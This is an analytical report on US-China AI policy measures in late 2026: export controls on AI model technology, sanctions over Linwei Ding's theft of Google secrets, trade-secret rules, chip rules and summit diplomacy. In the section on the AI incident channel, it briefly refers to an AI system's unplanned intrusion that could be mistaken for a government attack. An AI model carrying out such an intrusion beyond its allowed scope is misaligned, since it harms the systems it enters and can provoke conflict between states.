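Beijing acted first in October, but it targeted exports of Chinese technology. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 40 entries to China's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. One entry covers the core technology of large AI models, including their parameters, source code and design. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the entry applies to any model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in a prominent evaluation.

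By 20 October, the largest Chinese training runs had reached about a fifth of the first threshold. Four Chinese models, including K3, had passed the second. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so K3's published parameters would stay available. Moonshot might need permission to publish the parameters of K3's successor, depending on whether officials treat publication as an export.

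The proposal was open for comment until mid-November, but companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. They must register when they sell or license the technology abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. *Sanctions Update* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Steptoe, reports that Beijing barred Manus's co-founders from leaving China and then blocked the sale. ChinaTalk thinks the new controls are meant to protect intellectual property and state security. Beijing would have had both motives even if Washington had never mentioned distillation.

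On 19 October, the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's AI secrets. One was Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, founded by Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January. The others were MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor that also trains start-ups, and three affiliates. The sanctions may include freezing their American assets and restricting their access to banks. The department acted under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft. According to Steptoe, the United States had used the law only once before, and never against a Chinese target.

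The attribution behind these sanctions was unusually strong in one respect, because the judge had upheld Ding's theft convictions and in September sentenced him to a year in prison. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a share of the company.

MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan. It said it had received no warning and was trying to get the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). Four of the five sanctions depend on the supposed link between MiraclePlus and Zhisuan. The two sides therefore disagree about who shares responsibility for the theft, which is separate from whether Ding committed it. An investment normally leaves a contract, a bank transfer and an entry in a shareholder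 register, so this dispute should be easier to settle than one about the origin of a model's training data.

The State Department had accused particular companies of benefiting from a particular theft, but Beijing replied to a broader charge. The commerce ministry said that China's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'" and promised "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In the terms used earlier, the State Department had made an actor attribution, and the ministry answered with a source attribution. Both could be right, since Ding's theft may not have helped any leading Chinese model.

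On 26 October, a week after the sanctions, the ministry published draft rules on protecting Chinese trade secrets. The rules would let it investigate foreign companies and individuals. If it found that they had endangered China's national interests by infringing on trade secrets, it could bar them from investing or trading in China, keep their staff out of the country or revoke their staff's work permits. It could lift the penalties if the offender stopped the infringement or paid compensation. Steptoe points out that the ministry could act on a threat before any harm had occurred, which the American law does not allow. If the rules take effect, each government will be able to punish the other country's companies for thefts that its own officials judge to have happened.

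### Restrictions on chips in November

The measure with the greatest direct effect on Chinese AI was a rule on the use of advanced chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released it in November. It took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

Exporters now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This requirement applies anywhere in the world but exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files regular reports. According to VOA, BIS said in guidance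 issued on 1 December that it would consider applications from existing data centres case by case.

The threshold equals the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take about five months to train a model like DeepSeek's R1 and about two years to match the largest Chinese training runs so far. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still run experiments abroad, but would struggle to train a competitive flagship model in a single data centre or in several linked ones.

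BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing chip restrictions. The announcement did not mention distillation or theft. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule a response to loopholes that China had exploited "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

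On 23 November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, and the others were Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, and its affiliates. Officials will normally refuse licences to supply them.

The department cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not say that any of them had done so. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", saying that Apex had never diverted restricted chips (The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*). Alibaba's claim could be true without contradicting the department, because officials can find a risk without proving wrongdoing. A clean record is still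 some evidence of low risk.

### Did the accusations cause these measures?

A penalty that follows an accusation may seem to result from it even when officials had been preparing the penalty for years. The table shows whether each government justified its measure by alleging copying or theft, and what suggests that it would have acted anyway.

| Measure in 2026 | Did it rest on a charge of copying or theft? | Signs of an earlier cause |
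|---|---|---|
| China's draft export controls, 16 October | Apparently not | Beijing had already blocked the sale of Manus |
| US sanctions over Ding, 19 October | Yes, theft of Google's files | The criminal case began in 2024 |
| China's draft trade-secret rules, 26 October | Not on a specific charge | China had strengthened its trade-secret protections in June |
| US rule on overseas computing, 19 November | No, on evasion of chip controls | Chip controls date from 2022, and the House had passed a related bill by early 2026 |
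| US Entity List additions, 23 November | No, on the risk of chip diversion | The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024 |

None of these measures cites distillation as its reason. The closest thing to an official action against distillation is the September advisory's recommendation that American companies alter the answers they give suspected distillers. The companies would have to carry out that recommendation themselves.

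The choice of targets also suggests that distillation was not the main cause. If it had been, the companies at the centre of the dispute would probably have been among the first targets. The department added Megaspeed, a data centre company, to the Entity List, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Alibaba's case fits the distillation explanation better, because the agencies had accused it of distillation, but the department listed only one of its subsidiaries and gave a different reason.

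The overseas computing rule has an especially long history. In October 2023, BIS banned exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it did not say whether the ban covered Chinese companies renting time on chips owned by others. Such renting grew quickly in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Around January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to restrict it, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). On 31 May, seven weeks before Kratsios accused Moonshot, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences for chips meant for Chinese companies in other countries.

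That history explains why Washington wanted such a rule, but not why it came in November. The timing may have had little to do with accusations about the origin of Chinese models.

The July accusations may still have contributed to the November rule. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Nvidia servers in Thailand, and the rule restricts this practice. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. In July, Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had threatened penalties for copying. He may have been more willing to overrule doubters because he thought Chinese companies were stealing. But he also had a strong interest in keeping the American lead, so it is hard to tell how much the copying charge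 mattered.

China's October drafts are easier to explain by the value of Chinese technology. Steptoe argues that Beijing has more reason to guard its companies' secrets as those secrets become more valuable. The export proposal would also control hacking abilities, which fits the fear of AI-enabled cyberattack that Chen Yixin, the intelligence minister, expressed in September. The ministries published the proposal three days before the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, so those sanctions cannot have caused it.

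The trade-secret rules are the most likely to have been a direct reply. The ministry promised "necessary measures" on 20 October and published the draft six days later. Six days is very little time to write such an enforcement scheme, so officials had probably already started. The sanctions may have affected when they published the draft or how closely it resembled the American law.

Beijing has openly said when it was retaliating. In June 2026, it barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies in what it called a response to the Pentagon's expanded list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The ten included two producers of rare earths, the metals over which China has the most leverage. Beijing does not appear to have announced a similar penalty in response to the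 distillation charges.

### Bargaining and restraint

Trade bargaining explains both governments' restraint better than it explains their penalties. In November 2025, the United States suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. China agreed to allow exports of rare earths, gallium and other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025). In January 2026, the United States eased its review of some chip sales to China. When Bessent threatened sanctions in July, the two governments had a truce that a harsh penalty could end.

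Talks on AI began before the July accusations and continued after them. In May, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). On 21 July, the day of Bessent's threat, Reuters reported that AI would be on the agenda at the September summit. Asia Times (2026) found Chinese commentators who expected Washington to tighten its controls further and thought this would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

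Trump and Xi's meeting in Washington began as planned on 24 September, sixteen days after the advisory on distillation. They agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. They also agreed to extend the trade truce by two months and sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

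The incident channel could help prevent some of the mistakes described earlier, such as taking an AI system's unplanned intrusion for a government attack. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel's usefulness depends on details the governments had not published. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks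 to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Trump also limited what the country would share. He said after the summit that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that he was "not looking to open it up". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought this confidence made it easier for Trump to approve the talks. A belief that China is far behind can therefore calm a dispute for a while.

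The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only a broader remark by Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). China's published account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, although its foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the new rule that week.

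The commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle their disagreement over the rule. One powerful option was to let the suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later in November. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero advised Beijing not to bring back its controls on rare earths because she thought that would wreck the truce, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Earlier in the month, China had extended its suspension of an additional 24% tariff on American goods. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expected to discuss extending it at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

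American officials' decision to hold back DeepSeek's listing suggests that they thought listing the company at that moment would do more harm than good. It does not show that they doubted their accusations. They could impose the same penalty later without new evidence if the truce collapsed or Congress pressed them harder.

### How far the dispute has gone

By early December 2026, the known measures were all economic. Washington had imposed sanctions and licence requirements, and Beijing had made companies register technology exports and published two sets of draft rules. There is no public evidence that either government had sabotaged the other's AI projects, though successful sabotage would probably stay secret. The two militaries were planning to communicate better in a crisis. China's limits on rare earth exports were the most damaging economic retaliation of the period, but they began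 in 2025 in response to American tariffs, before most of the accusations about copying.

The accusations probably raised tensions a little. They gave American officials another reason to distrust Chinese companies and Beijing another grievance. The sanctions over Ding's theft may also have sped up the Chinese draft on trade secrets. Trade, chips and military rivalry would have produced most of the other measures even without the accusations.

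No known measure followed from an attribution that has since proved false. The September advisory contains impossible dates, but no announced penalty appears to depend on them. Kratsios's claim about Fable is contested, and Moonshot has not been punished for it. Penalties did follow in two other contested cases, those of the alleged spy at the centre of the Nvidia scandal and the supposed risk of diversion at Apex.

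The penalty against MiraclePlus is the one most likely to have been based on a mistake. If its records show that it never invested in Zhisuan, then the State Department sanctioned four organisations because of a false link to a real theft. Even so, the error would not necessarily have caused the Chinese response, because Beijing objected to the sanctions on all five organisations, including the company that Ding founded.
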